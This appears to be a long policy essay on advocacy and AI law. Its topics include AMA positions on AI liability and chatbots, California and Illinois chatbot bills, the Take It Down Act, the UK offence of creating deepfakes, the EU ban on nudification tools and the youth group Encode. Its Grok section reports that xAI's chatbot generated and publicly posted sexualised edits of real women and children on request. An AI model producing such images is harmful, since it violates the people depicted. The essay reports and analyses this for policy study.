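Kennedy told the summit that OpenAI's Sam Altman considered it malpractice for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. Felipe Millon, who runs OpenAI's sales to government, said much the same at the event. OpenAI and Anthropic were among its sponsors.

Current law gives cautious doctors a reason to ignore AI when it disagrees with normal practice, which may be when it is most useful. Courts judge a doctor against the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done. In a podcast that Littrell quotes, Richard Anderson, who chairs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said that a doctor who follows unusual advice from AI, and whose patient then comes to harm, has by definition violated that standard. If the patient does well, there is no lawsuit, but the doctor gets no legal credit either. Anderson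 expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, bit by bit.

In November 2026 the AMA asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wanted AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for any harmful errors it caused. The AMA presented these proposals as a framework for "clear accountability".

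Some of the examples Bettelheim reports are persuasive. Legal and medical experts worry that AI used to sort incoming patients might misjudge how ill someone is without the attending doctor knowing. The AMA's example is AI that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to check. Making the doctor pay in either case would be unfair and would do little to improve the software.

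But shielding doctors from liability could leave patients with nobody to sue. Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If a legislature shielded doctors and left such agreements alone, a family in the same position could lose against both the doctors and the developer. Hospitals generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid extra monitoring that ignores a product's actual risk. The protections for doctors may therefore be easier to pass than those for patients, so a legislator who supports the AMA's plan would do well to keep both in the same bill.

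### Chatbots and California's two bills

Many people now ask chatbots health questions without involving a doctor. In letters to three congressional caucuses, the AMA asked Congress for safeguards on chatbots in mental health care. Chatbots would have to disclose that they are AI and could not present themselves as licensed clinicians. They could not diagnose or treat mental health conditions without regulatory review. Developers would have to build in ways to detect self-harm risk and immediately refer users to help. They would also have to monitor safety, report harmful incidents and limit the data they collect. The AMA also wanted Congress to discourage or prohibit advertising in these products, especially to minors.

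California's legislature had acted first, passing two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. Paediatricians, youth activists and bereaved parents all had some part in the campaigns.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored it. The bill barred companies from offering children companion chatbots without guardrails against encouraging self-harm, eating disorders or illegal activity, having sexual conversations, or giving mental health advice. Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) lists the American Academy of Pediatrics' California organisation and the youth-founded group Encode among more than two dozen supporters. Adam Billen of Encode told senators that political leaders had promised not to repeat their mistakes with social media.

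The campaign relied heavily on individual deaths. Common Sense Media named three teenagers who had taken their own lives after confiding in AI: Sewell Setzer III in Florida, Adam Raine in California and Juliana Peralta in Colorado. Two weeks later, the number of supporting organisations had grown to nearly 70, including the California Catholic Conference, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). The psychologist Nina Kaiser was among the bill's most vocal individual backers. The legislature had passed the bill by then, so the new supporters could influence only Governor Gavin Newsom.

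Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, writing in his veto message that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally amount to a ban on minors using these products. The worry was reasonable, because the final text allowed a companion chatbot for children only if it was not "foreseeably capable" of the listed harms, and no developer can promise that a chatbot will never say the wrong thing. A paediatrician might answer that this is a reason to keep the product away from children, just as a drug company can't sell a drug for children without showing that it is safe for them. Newsom and the bill's backers disagreed less about the danger than about who should bear the risk when a product's safety is uncertain.

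Newsom signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, on the same day. It requires companion chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content, and the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. These duties mostly require companies to have procedures, so a company can comply even if its chatbot sometimes fails. People injured by a violation can sue.

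Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, campaigned for SB 243, but Common Sense Media told Newsom that AB 1064 was the only chatbot bill on his desk that would protect children. Garcia and other bereaved parents later joined the fight against federal preemption.

The paediatricians took part in this campaign, and Common Sense Media formally sponsored the bill. It is hard to credit either with changing California law, because the bill failed. They may have made SB 243 look like a moderate alternative that the governor could sign, but he might have signed it anyway.

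After the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot initiative on children and AI, and OpenAI filed a competing one. In January 2026 they merged the two into a single measure that would require companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and undergo independent safety audits. An initiative gives its backers some leverage before the vote, because California lets them withdraw it if the legislature passes something they prefer. The merger also gave an AI developer a role in the drafting, which paediatricians do not appear to have had on AB 1064.

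### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois regulated therapy services rather than companion chatbots. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2025, bars anyone from using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

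The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the law. Earlier in 2025, the American Psychological Association had made a similar case nationally, warning the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that pose as therapists. Like the AMA's policy on medical licences, the Illinois law reserves a job for qualified professionals.

The AMA's own request to Congress was less strict. It would let a chatbot treat mental illness after regulatory review, so a company with good evidence could win approval. In Illinois, the same company could not offer the service without a licensed professional, however good its evidence.

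The law is also easier to enforce against a product that calls itself a therapist than against a general chatbot. Yet a teenager who tells a general chatbot such as ChatGPT that life is not worth living may be in more danger than someone who has booked a therapy session. SB 243's suicide protocol and the crisis detection that the AMA requested come closer to addressing that situation.

### Protecting patients or protecting doctors

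The obvious objection is that doctors want to protect their work. Landi cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. The AMA also opposes competition from other people, and has campaigned against Wisconsin optometrists who perform eye surgery. It may want doctors in charge, rather than optometrists or chatbots, because it cares about patients' safety, but it also has an income to protect.

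Doctors have money at stake in this debate, and so do others. Khosla invests in technology companies, and Millon was selling AI to the government when he said it was malpractice not to use it. Financial interests are a reason to examine an argument more closely, but they don't prove it wrong.

Some of these demands serve doctors' own interests more than others. Limits on advertising in mental health chatbots would earn doctors very little. Audits of insurers' software would help doctors to get paid and patients to get treated. The licensing policy deserves the most suspicion, because it requires the licence holder to be human. It would exclude an autonomous tool even if a developer one day produced the safety and effectiveness data that the AMA asked for in June.

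The best defence of that rule is that patients need somebody to answer for their care. A licensing board can suspend a doctor, a court can question one, and a doctor who has to tell a family what went wrong has a strong reason to be careful. These reasons don't apply to software, but some apply to its developer, since a patient can sue a company and a regulator can order it to withdraw a product. A company may be better able to pay damages than a family doctor. So the need for accountability doesn't by itself require a human at every step, and a doctor who approves hundreds of automated refills in an afternoon is accountable mainly in a formal sense.

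The AMA's liability policy makes its position harder to defend. It is awkward to argue that a doctor must direct the AI because patients need an accountable human, and also that the doctor should not be liable when the AI injures somebody. The AMA can reasonably reply that doctors should answer for their own judgement and not for faults they could not have detected. But the shield Bettelheim describes covers physicians who used a product as intended, which could include a doctor who had every chance to notice the mistake. A shield limited to errors that a competent doctor could not have caught would fit the argument better.

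The AMA acknowledges that AI tools may help more people get mental health support. For someone who has waited months for a psychiatrist, the alternative to a chatbot may be no care at all. A rule that guarantees an accountable human does little for patients who cannot get an appointment.

### How this bears on frontier bills

Some of the AMA's requests resemble parts of the frontier AI laws. It wants chatbot developers to report harmful incidents and insurers' AI to be audited repeatedly. But these requests concern errors that affect individual patients, which the frontier laws mostly don't cover. A doctor could support them all without having a view on frontier models, and the AMA's clinical policies don't show where any medical association stood on California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315.

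Federal preemption affects both kinds of law more directly. The preamble to the AMA resolution on model state legislation mentioned that the US House of Representatives had approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate left out of its version. Depending on its wording, such a moratorium could block state limits on AI prescribing as well as state rules for frontier developers. But the AMA has also warned a Senate committee that fragmented or duplicative rules could slow AI adoption, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*. Technology companies make a similar complaint when they ask Congress to replace state laws with a single national standard.

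## Women's organisations and the laws on sexual deepfakes

Congress has passed few laws on AI, but in May 2025 it made publishing a sexual deepfake a federal crime. Women's and survivors' groups had pressed for a law of this kind for more than a decade, at first in response to real photographs. England and Wales have since made it an offence to create such an image, and European Union negotiators have agreed to ban AI systems that lack safeguards against making them. That ban gained support after a scandal over xAI's chatbot, Grok.

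### From "revenge porn" to sexual abuse

Campaigners first opposed what newspapers called revenge porn, private pictures that someone, often a former partner, posted to humiliate the woman in them. Many campaigners disliked the term because "revenge" implies that the woman provoked it. In 2017 two British legal scholars, Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley, proposed "image-based sexual abuse" instead. They placed such abuse on a continuum with other sexual violence because it violates sexual autonomy and most of its victims are women.

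The first face-swapped pornography appeared on Reddit at the end of that year. McGlynn and Rackley's argument easily covers deepfakes, because someone has turned a woman into sexual material without her consent. An argument based on privacy is harder to apply, because the picture is false and nobody has leaked anything.

Other advocates adopted the idea. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, called the sharing of such images, real or fake, "a form of sexual abuse" in a memo supporting the US bill (ARI, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Is on Sound Legal Footing*, an opinion piece published on the day of the House vote, used almost the same sentence.

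If the image is abuse, somebody committed it and the police should investigate. In 2022 Congress gave victims a weaker remedy, the right to sue people who shared intimate images of them. The Congressional Research Service noted that it was unsettled whether this covered altered images. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and the victim may not know whom to sue. If the abuse continues for as long as people can see the picture, removing it quickly matters as much as punishing anyone. An app that exists to undress women in photographs looks rather like a weapon, so the natural response is to ban it. These remedies apply to the person who posts the image, the platform that hosts it and the company that makes the tool.

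Some supporters of the US bill did not see the problem as one of consent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements, includes the National Organization for Women (NOW), which also backed California's vetoed frontier AI bill, SB 1047. NOW's president wrote that Congress must protect women and not the profits of companies that endanger them. The same document includes Porn Free Colorado and Citizens for Decency, which praised the senators for believing in the founding fathers' moral standards. Critics thought the law would also remove some consensual images, but a group that objects to pornography in general has little reason to worry about that.

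### Where the 96% and the 99% come from

Campaigners often say that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic and that 99% of the people targeted are women. The two figures come from different studies, four years apart.

Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online for *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) and classed 96% as pornographic. Home Security Heroes, a website that reviews identity-protection products, counted 95,820 videos for *2023 State of Deepfakes*. It found that 98% were pornographic and that women made up 99% of the people in those.

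Both businesses stood to gain from alarm about deepfakes, though that doesn't make their counts wrong. The bigger problem is that the counts are old. Since 2023, video generators have let anyone make a realistic clip of a politician or a talking dog, so the pornographic share of all deepfake videos is probably much lower now, even if the number of pornographic ones is far higher. The studies also looked at videos on public websites, mostly of singers and actresses, so they don't measure how often schoolboys make still deepfakes of classmates and send them to friends.

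Surveys give some idea of how many people have been victims of sexual deepfakes. Thorn, a US child-protection nonprofit, reported in 2025 on a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. About one in eight knew someone who had been targeted by a sexual deepfake as a minor, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for a 2024 study, and 2.2% reported being victims. In February 2026 the UN children's agency, UNICEF, estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims in the previous year. All these figures may be too low, because victims may not know the images exist.

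### What the Take It Down Act makes a crime

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of identifiable people online. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", which are images that have been made or altered with AI or other software and that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones.

To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person shown did not consent, and that the publisher either intended or caused psychological, financial or reputational harm. The offence does not cover a matter of public concern, or anything that the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. For a forgery of a child, prosecutors must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody sexually. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the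 victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. For threatening to publish a forgery, the maximums are 18 months and 30 months.

Making such an image and keeping it is not an offence under the Act. Some accounts get this wrong, including the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Report 119-82* (2025), which says the bill makes "creation and publication" a crime. The Act also does not ban the tools used to make these images.

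The other main part of the law requires platforms to remove images on request. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for this. They must remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies. The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, has to sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual. The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host material from users, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual images. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty.

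### Who got the Act passed

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill. Cruz said Elliston Berry and her mother inspired it, according to Ortutay of the Associated Press. Snapchat had refused for nearly a year to remove a sexual deepfake of Berry, made when she was 14, until she and her mother visited Cruz's office. If Cruz's account is right, one family did more to start the bill than any organisation.

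The organisations were important later, when they pressed Congress to pass the bill. Nearly 90 groups and companies supported it when the Senate first passed it in 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Unanimously Passes Cruz-Klobuchar Bill Stopping AI 'Revenge Porn'*. RAINN, the largest US organisation against sexual violence, led 23 other groups in a letter calling for its passage. The House did not vote in time, so the sponsors had to start again in 2025. That April, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children organised a letter to House leaders, signed by more than 185 organisations, survivors and relatives, according to the committee's *ICYMI*. First Lady Melania Trump also lobbied for the bill. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

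Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok also supported the law. Large platforms already employed people to remove images, and the criminal part of the law applied to their users. Because the technology industry, the police, feminists and religious conservatives all backed the law, it is hard to say how much difference any one group's support made.

The bill's wording is easier to trace. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, is president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a nonprofit that helps victims of online abuse. In *A "Victory for Survivors" or "Bittersweet News"*, Williams (2025) quotes Franks as writing that the bill used much of the language of a model federal law she drafted in 2013, along with wording she had developed on sexual forgeries. This is her own account, but anyone can check it by comparing the texts. She was also criticising the bill at the time, so she had less reason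 than most to exaggerate her part in it.

Senator Cory Booker held up the bill in 2024, while victims' families pressed for it to move, and obtained some modest changes, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025). He was a co-sponsor by the time the Senate passed it. No changes were possible in the House, where Democrats on the committee complained that the Republican majority would not consider amendments because it wanted the exact version the Senate had passed. The letter from 185 organisations therefore could not have affected the text, though it may have helped to get a vote.

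### The removal rule and its critics

Franks called the bill's passage "bittersweet". She welcomed the criminal offence but called the removal rule a "poison pill" that would probably hurt victims more than it helped them.

The Act's removal rule covers more images than its criminal offence does. A newspaper that publishes a photograph of a topless protest commits no offence, because the protester chose to undress in public. But the exceptions for public exposure and public concern apply only to the offence, so they do not protect the photograph from a removal request. Ortutay reports other examples from CCRI, including commercial pornography and pictures of a subway flasher that police have circulated to find him.

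The Act also gives platforms an incentive to remove images. A platform is not liable for taking down a lawful image in good faith, but it can face a large fine for leaving up an unlawful one. The Act sets no penalty of its own for a false request. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, reports that both CCRI and the libertarian Cato Institute compared the Act unfavourably with US copyright law. Copyright law lets people contest the removal of something they posted.

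Civil-liberties groups made similar arguments. In a February 2025 letter to senators, they called nonconsensual images "profoundly harmful" but warned that the rule would also remove other speech (CDT, 2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which signed the letter, expected platforms to rely on crude automatic filters because 48 hours is rarely long enough to check a claim. EFF lists the Authors Guild and the sex-education group SIECUS among the other signatories.

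President Trump strengthened the critics' case when he said he would use the bill himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". He had also tried to fire two FTC commissioners, so Democrats doubted that the agency would enforce the rule impartially.

For supporters, the harm caused by waiting mattered more. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who had found deepfakes of herself, told Williams that girls with no recourse "couldn't wait another moment". Almost a year of refusals from Snapchat is a good argument for a deadline, but Congress could have kept the 48 hours and still added safeguards, by extending the exceptions to cover removal and penalising people who knowingly made false requests. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, proposed an amendment against false reports, but it was voted down.

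CCRI's own position is less clear. Cruz's committee said in 2024 that CCRI had signed a letter with Microsoft and the missing children's centre urging Congress to pass the bill, which already included the 48-hour rule. By April 2025 CCRI was calling the rule unconstitutionally vague. It may have hoped to fix the problem before the final vote. If a court strikes down the rule, the Act allows the criminal offence to remain in force.

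### Enforcement so far

The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who had harassed several women, including former partners. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 AI models on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*).

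The headline makes the Act look harsher than it is. Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene material depicting child sexual abuse. Those crimes probably account for most of the sentence. Still, the Act let prosecutors charge him over the deepfakes, which no Ohio law specifically covered.

Other cases involved far more images. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men with posting thousands of images and videos of actresses, politicians and acquaintances (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*). In June 2026 the government seized two domains that hosted hundreds of thousands of deepfakes (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). Closing a site like that may help more women than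 convicting one of its users, although the operators can try to reopen it under another name. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warned that these cases were becoming harder to prosecute.

The FTC began enforcing the removal rule on 19 May 2026, after reminding 15 large technology companies of their obligations. It then warned 12 websites offering "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. Each violation could cost up to $53,088. However, a nudify site could resolve that complaint by adding a request form and still sell its tool. In September the agency used *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) to ask victims to report platforms that missed the removal deadline.

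### England and Wales make creation a crime

Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024. Campaigners also wanted to criminalise creating one, even if nobody else saw it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended against this in 2022.

There is a case for the commission's view, since nobody would prosecute a man for imagining a colleague naked, or probably for making a rough sketch of her, and a picture that stays on his laptop may never affect her. But a realistic fake is easy to copy, and he can use it to threaten her at any time. A woman who discovers one learns that somebody she knows has been using her in this way, which many victims describe as a violation in itself.

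In April 2024 the Conservative government proposed making it an offence to create sexual deepfakes, but only if the maker wanted sexual gratification or intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. McGlynn and others objected that motives are hard to prove, and that a defendant could say he had done it for a joke or for money. They wanted the offence to depend only on whether the woman had consented. The proposal lapsed when the government called an election.

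The End Violence Against Women Coalition (EVAW), an alliance of British women's organisations, campaigned for this with McGlynn, the magazine *Glamour* and the group #NotYourPorn. They also asked for better civil remedies, education in schools, money for support services and an online abuse commission. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a consent-based bill in September 2024. The new Labour government did not back it, so Owen pursued the same changes through a government data bill.

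The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence, regardless of motive, to intentionally create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. It also covers asking someone else to make the image, which Owen's bill had included and the 2024 proposal had not. This is the clearest case of campaigners changing a deepfake law, because the earlier proposal, their objection to it and the final wording are all public. Owen deserves much of the credit because, unlike the campaigners, she had a seat in Parliament.

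The coalition's other requests were less successful in that Act, and ministers had not yet brought the creation offence into force when the Grok scandal began.

### What happened with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would edit photographs of women on request. They replied to women's posts and asked it to put the women in bikinis or otherwise undress them. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the pictures were of children. Elon Musk, who controls xAI and X, at first treated the trend as a joke and asked for a bikini picture of himself, as Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn recount on the technology blog Techdirt. He later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal material would "suffer consequences".

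The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had previously sued, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 images. The total includes pictures of people in swimwear, and the researchers could not tell how many of the people were real or had consented. Even if only a tenth of the images were nonconsensual, that would be around 300,000.

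Unlike a nudify app on an obscure website, the tool was a general-purpose chatbot whose developer also owned the network where the images appeared, and users did not have to install anything. The US removal rule would not take effect for another four months. Even then, it would not have covered many of the bikini pictures, because the Act's definition of an intimate image generally requires nudity or sexual conduct.

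Women's organisations put pressure on several institutions at once. EVAW criticised the British government for its delay over the creation offence. In the United States, NOW, the feminist group UltraViolet and 26 other organisations wrote to Apple and Google on 14 January 2026, asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores. The stores' rules already prohibited this sort of content, so the groups were asking only for enforcement. Apple and Google were good targets because they could have acted quickly, but both kept the apps.

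xAI restricted Grok's images on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, which the British prime minister's office criticised as turning the abuse into a premium service. On 14 January, the day of the app-store letter, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The letter probably had little to do with it. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by then, the British communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation, and so had California's attorney general. The European Commission followed on 26 January.

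The British government was easier to persuade. In December it promised to ban nudification tools. It brought the creation offence into force on 6 February and proposed its own 48-hour removal rule later that month. Before most people had heard of the scandal, EVAW and its allies were already asking for the offence to come into force, but ministers acted only once the scandal was in the news.

In the US, the argument turned to who was responsible. Several people sued xAI over the images. Police arrested some users for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after reports from X, and by July xAI was itself suing a user. xAI can present itself as another injured party if the abuser is the person who typed the request, but if the tool is the problem, the company should have built it differently. Women's groups had described sexual deepfakes as violence to argue for both criminal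 penalties and bans, and that description does not settle which matters more.

### Banning the tool

Minnesota's legislature chose to ban nudification tools. Campaigners for the ban included a group of women who had discovered that a male friend had used a nudification site on pictures of about 80 women he knew. He had apparently not shared the images, so a law against publication would have done little to help them. In July 2026 xAI sued to block the new law. Masnick, who had criticised Musk over Grok, called the law badly drafted, far too broad and fairly clearly unconstitutional under the First Amendment. Such a ban has to distinguish apps made for abuse from ordinary image software that can be used for it, which is particularly difficult with general-purpose chatbots.

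The EU tried to solve this problem by focusing on safeguards. Its 2024 directive on violence against women already gave member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes likely to cause serious harm. The AI Act, its main law on AI, has rules for general-purpose models and a short list of banned practices, but that list did not originally include nudification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to simplify the Act, but they did not mention nudification.

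After the Grok scandal, members of the European Parliament proposed a ban, and national governments included one in their negotiating position. The two sides agreed on the ban in May 2026, and it applies from 2 December. It covers AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexual images of identifiable people, systems that developers put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent this, and people who use AI to make such material. Breaking one of the Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

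The provision on reasonable measures extends the law to companies like xAI. It applies to general-purpose chatbots as well as single-purpose apps, and regulators do not need to show that the developer wanted anyone to make the images. Much will depend on what regulators accept as reasonable, since users keep finding ways around filters. Developers could also block too much, including medical diagrams and paintings of nudes.

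Unlike the US frontier laws, the ban applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model or whether dozens of people die in a single incident. For women's organisations, this makes it a more useful way to regulate a frontier developer than SB 53. It is unclear how much credit these organisations deserve for the ban. The proposal changed between November and May, and the members who wanted the ban cited Grok, but so did child-protection groups and several governments. Campaigners had spent years persuading legislators that these images were a form of violence, which may be why so few legislators argued in January that Grok's users were only having fun.

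## Youth groups, the climate comparison and the call for rules by 2030

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice (now Encode) in 2020, at 15, to oppose the use of algorithms in criminal justice. In 2024 the group published 22 recommendations on AI for world leaders to adopt by 2030, including a global authority over the most capable models. The group often compared AI with climate change. Youth climate groups also campaigned on AI, but mostly to stop data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, from being built.

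### From bail algorithms to catastrophic risk

In November 2020 Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with software that estimated the risk of releasing a defendant. Revanur had read a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that similar software labelled Black people as likely future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white people, according to Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech*. She and 15 other teenagers wrote opinion articles, held events and organised phone calls to voters.

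Voters rejected the measure by 13 percentage points. The teenagers were a small part of the opposition, which also included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Human Rights Watch and the bail bond industry, whose business the measure would have ended. The result left cash bail in place, which many critics of the software also thought unfair.

By June 2021 Encode Justice had more than a dozen US chapters, and its members were lobbying for a national ban on facial recognition. Its education director estimated that the group's classroom talks had reached more than 3,000 students in four months. Revanur said that young people had risen up over climate and guns but not yet over technology, as BusinessLIVE's *US youth activists fight for 'algorithmic justice'* (2021) reported.

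At that stage she thought the main danger was that courts and employers would trust AI that wasn't good enough. Friends tried to persuade her that much more capable systems were coming, but she didn't believe them. She told 80,000 Hours that using ChatGPT, which came out in her first year at university, changed her mind, though in 2023 she had told Politico that the turning point was a newspaper article about a manipulative chatbot. Either way, she changed her mind because of what AI products could already do. That was a good reason to expect faster progress, but it doesn't by itself show that future systems would escape human control.

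Encode Justice's demands became much stronger within months. In May 2023 it led ten youth organisations in asking Congress and the White House to put more young people on AI advisory boards. By October it was calling for a federal licensing system in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. Before releasing an advanced AI system, a developer would have had to show that it was safe and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. The letter warned that people might struggle to control AI that surpassed them at most tasks, but also insisted that Congress could address both that danger and existing harms such as biased algorithms.

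### What the 2030 call asked for

In *AI 2030* (2024), Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues set out what they called their generation's platform. Revanur was 19 and her four co-authors were all 22. They published it in May, a few days before governments met in Seoul for an AI safety summit.

Nine of the 22 recommendations are about trust and human connection. They include having companies label AI-generated content, limit the spread of deepfakes and make it continuously clear to users that they are talking to a machine. The labelling requirement is also meant to protect online anonymity, by sparing people from having to prove they are human. Another four recommendations concern rights, and include independent audits for discrimination and a way to seek redress. The economic proposals are a global retraining fund and, if AI displaces enough workers, government consideration of a universal basic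 income. The recommendations also include a treaty against fully autonomous offensive weapons.

The most capable models come up mainly in the last four recommendations. Governments would jointly create a global authority to set safety standards, limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and monitor the movement of large-scale computing hardware. A separate research institute, similar to the European physics laboratory CERN, would work on making models easier to understand and control. Each country would track the training of large general-purpose models, require evaluations of the most advanced ones and make negligent developers liable for harm. The three state frontier laws partly match the proposed national rules, but they rely more on disclosure and state penalties than on liability.

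The signatories were an unusual mixture. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both warned about losing control of AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI. Others were Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher; Maya Wiley, who led a civil rights coalition; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who had campaigned for years on climate justice. More than 300 people signed within about a day, according to *AI 2030 AI policy roadmap*, an online post that welcomed the call and said there had been little youth activism about AI.

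As with the doctors' one-sentence statement, it is hard to tell from a signature what the signer wanted most. A civil rights leader may have signed because of the discrimination audits and a computer scientist because of the global authority, and neither had to say whether they would give up one to get the other.

The call resembles climate campaigning in several ways. It includes a demand that leaders leave young people "a livable future", and it cites climate change and nuclear weapons as problems that need international coordination. It also shares the 2030 deadline, which climate campaigners took from a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That report found that emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by then to limit warming to 1.5°C. The AI deadline has no comparable calculation behind it, but it gives campaigners a date on which to judge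 governments. In an interview that Encode republished, Revanur said the list was in many ways also "a to-do list for us".

*AI 2030* borrowed less from the climate movement's tactics. Politico had described Revanur as the closest thing her movement had to Greta Thunberg, the Swedish activist who began the school strikes for the climate at 15, but *AI 2030* was a policy document that a former president had signed.

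### A danger that the young inherit

People arguing about AI use climate change as an analogy and also point to the harm that data centres directly do to the climate. AI campaigns also draw experienced activists from the climate movement. Evidence for one of these connections does little to support the others, though they are easy to confuse.

The analogy with climate change is that one generation creates a danger and the next has to live with it. Revanur made this argument when launching the 2030 call. She said world leaders had a particular duty to "the generation that's actually going to inherit the impacts", according to the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*.

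The generational argument about climate change has a physical basis. Much of the carbon dioxide from burning oil stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a 70-year-old has benefited from the oil but will miss most of the damage. Some of the harms from AI also fall more heavily on the young. A student may spend four years training for a job that no longer exists by graduation, while a worker close to retirement loses very little.

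Catastrophic risk fits the climate analogy less well, especially if the catastrophe might come soon. A pandemic started with an AI model's help in 2029 would kill old people as well as young people. Revanur now thinks that the US president elected in 2028 could be in office during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. On that timetable, politicians who fail to act would face the consequences themselves, which weakens the complaint about unfairness between generations but gives older politicians a selfish reason to listen.

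Young people would still lose more years of life in a disaster, but they would also gain more years from any medical advances that AI produced. The 2030 call says they have the most to gain as well as the most to lose. So their age is a reason to consult them, but it doesn't determine how cautious legislators should be.

The climate comparison is also not very encouraging if AI needs the same kind of coordination between governments within a few years, because climate policy mostly shows how slow it can be. Governments agreed a United Nations climate convention in 1992, and global emissions are much higher now than they were then.

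### How much electricity and water data centres use

Data centres would be a problem for the climate even if every AI model were perfectly safe. They used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an analysis by the International Energy Agency. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The whole world used 28,600 TWh that year, as the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports, so the data centres' share was:

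485 ÷ 28,600 = 0.017, or 1.7%

This includes the computers behind email, banking and streamed films, so the share for AI alone is smaller. Electricity use by data centres rose 17% in 2025, while the world's total rose 3%. Data centres accounted for roughly 70 TWh of about 830 TWh of extra demand, or about 8%. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. It expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation.

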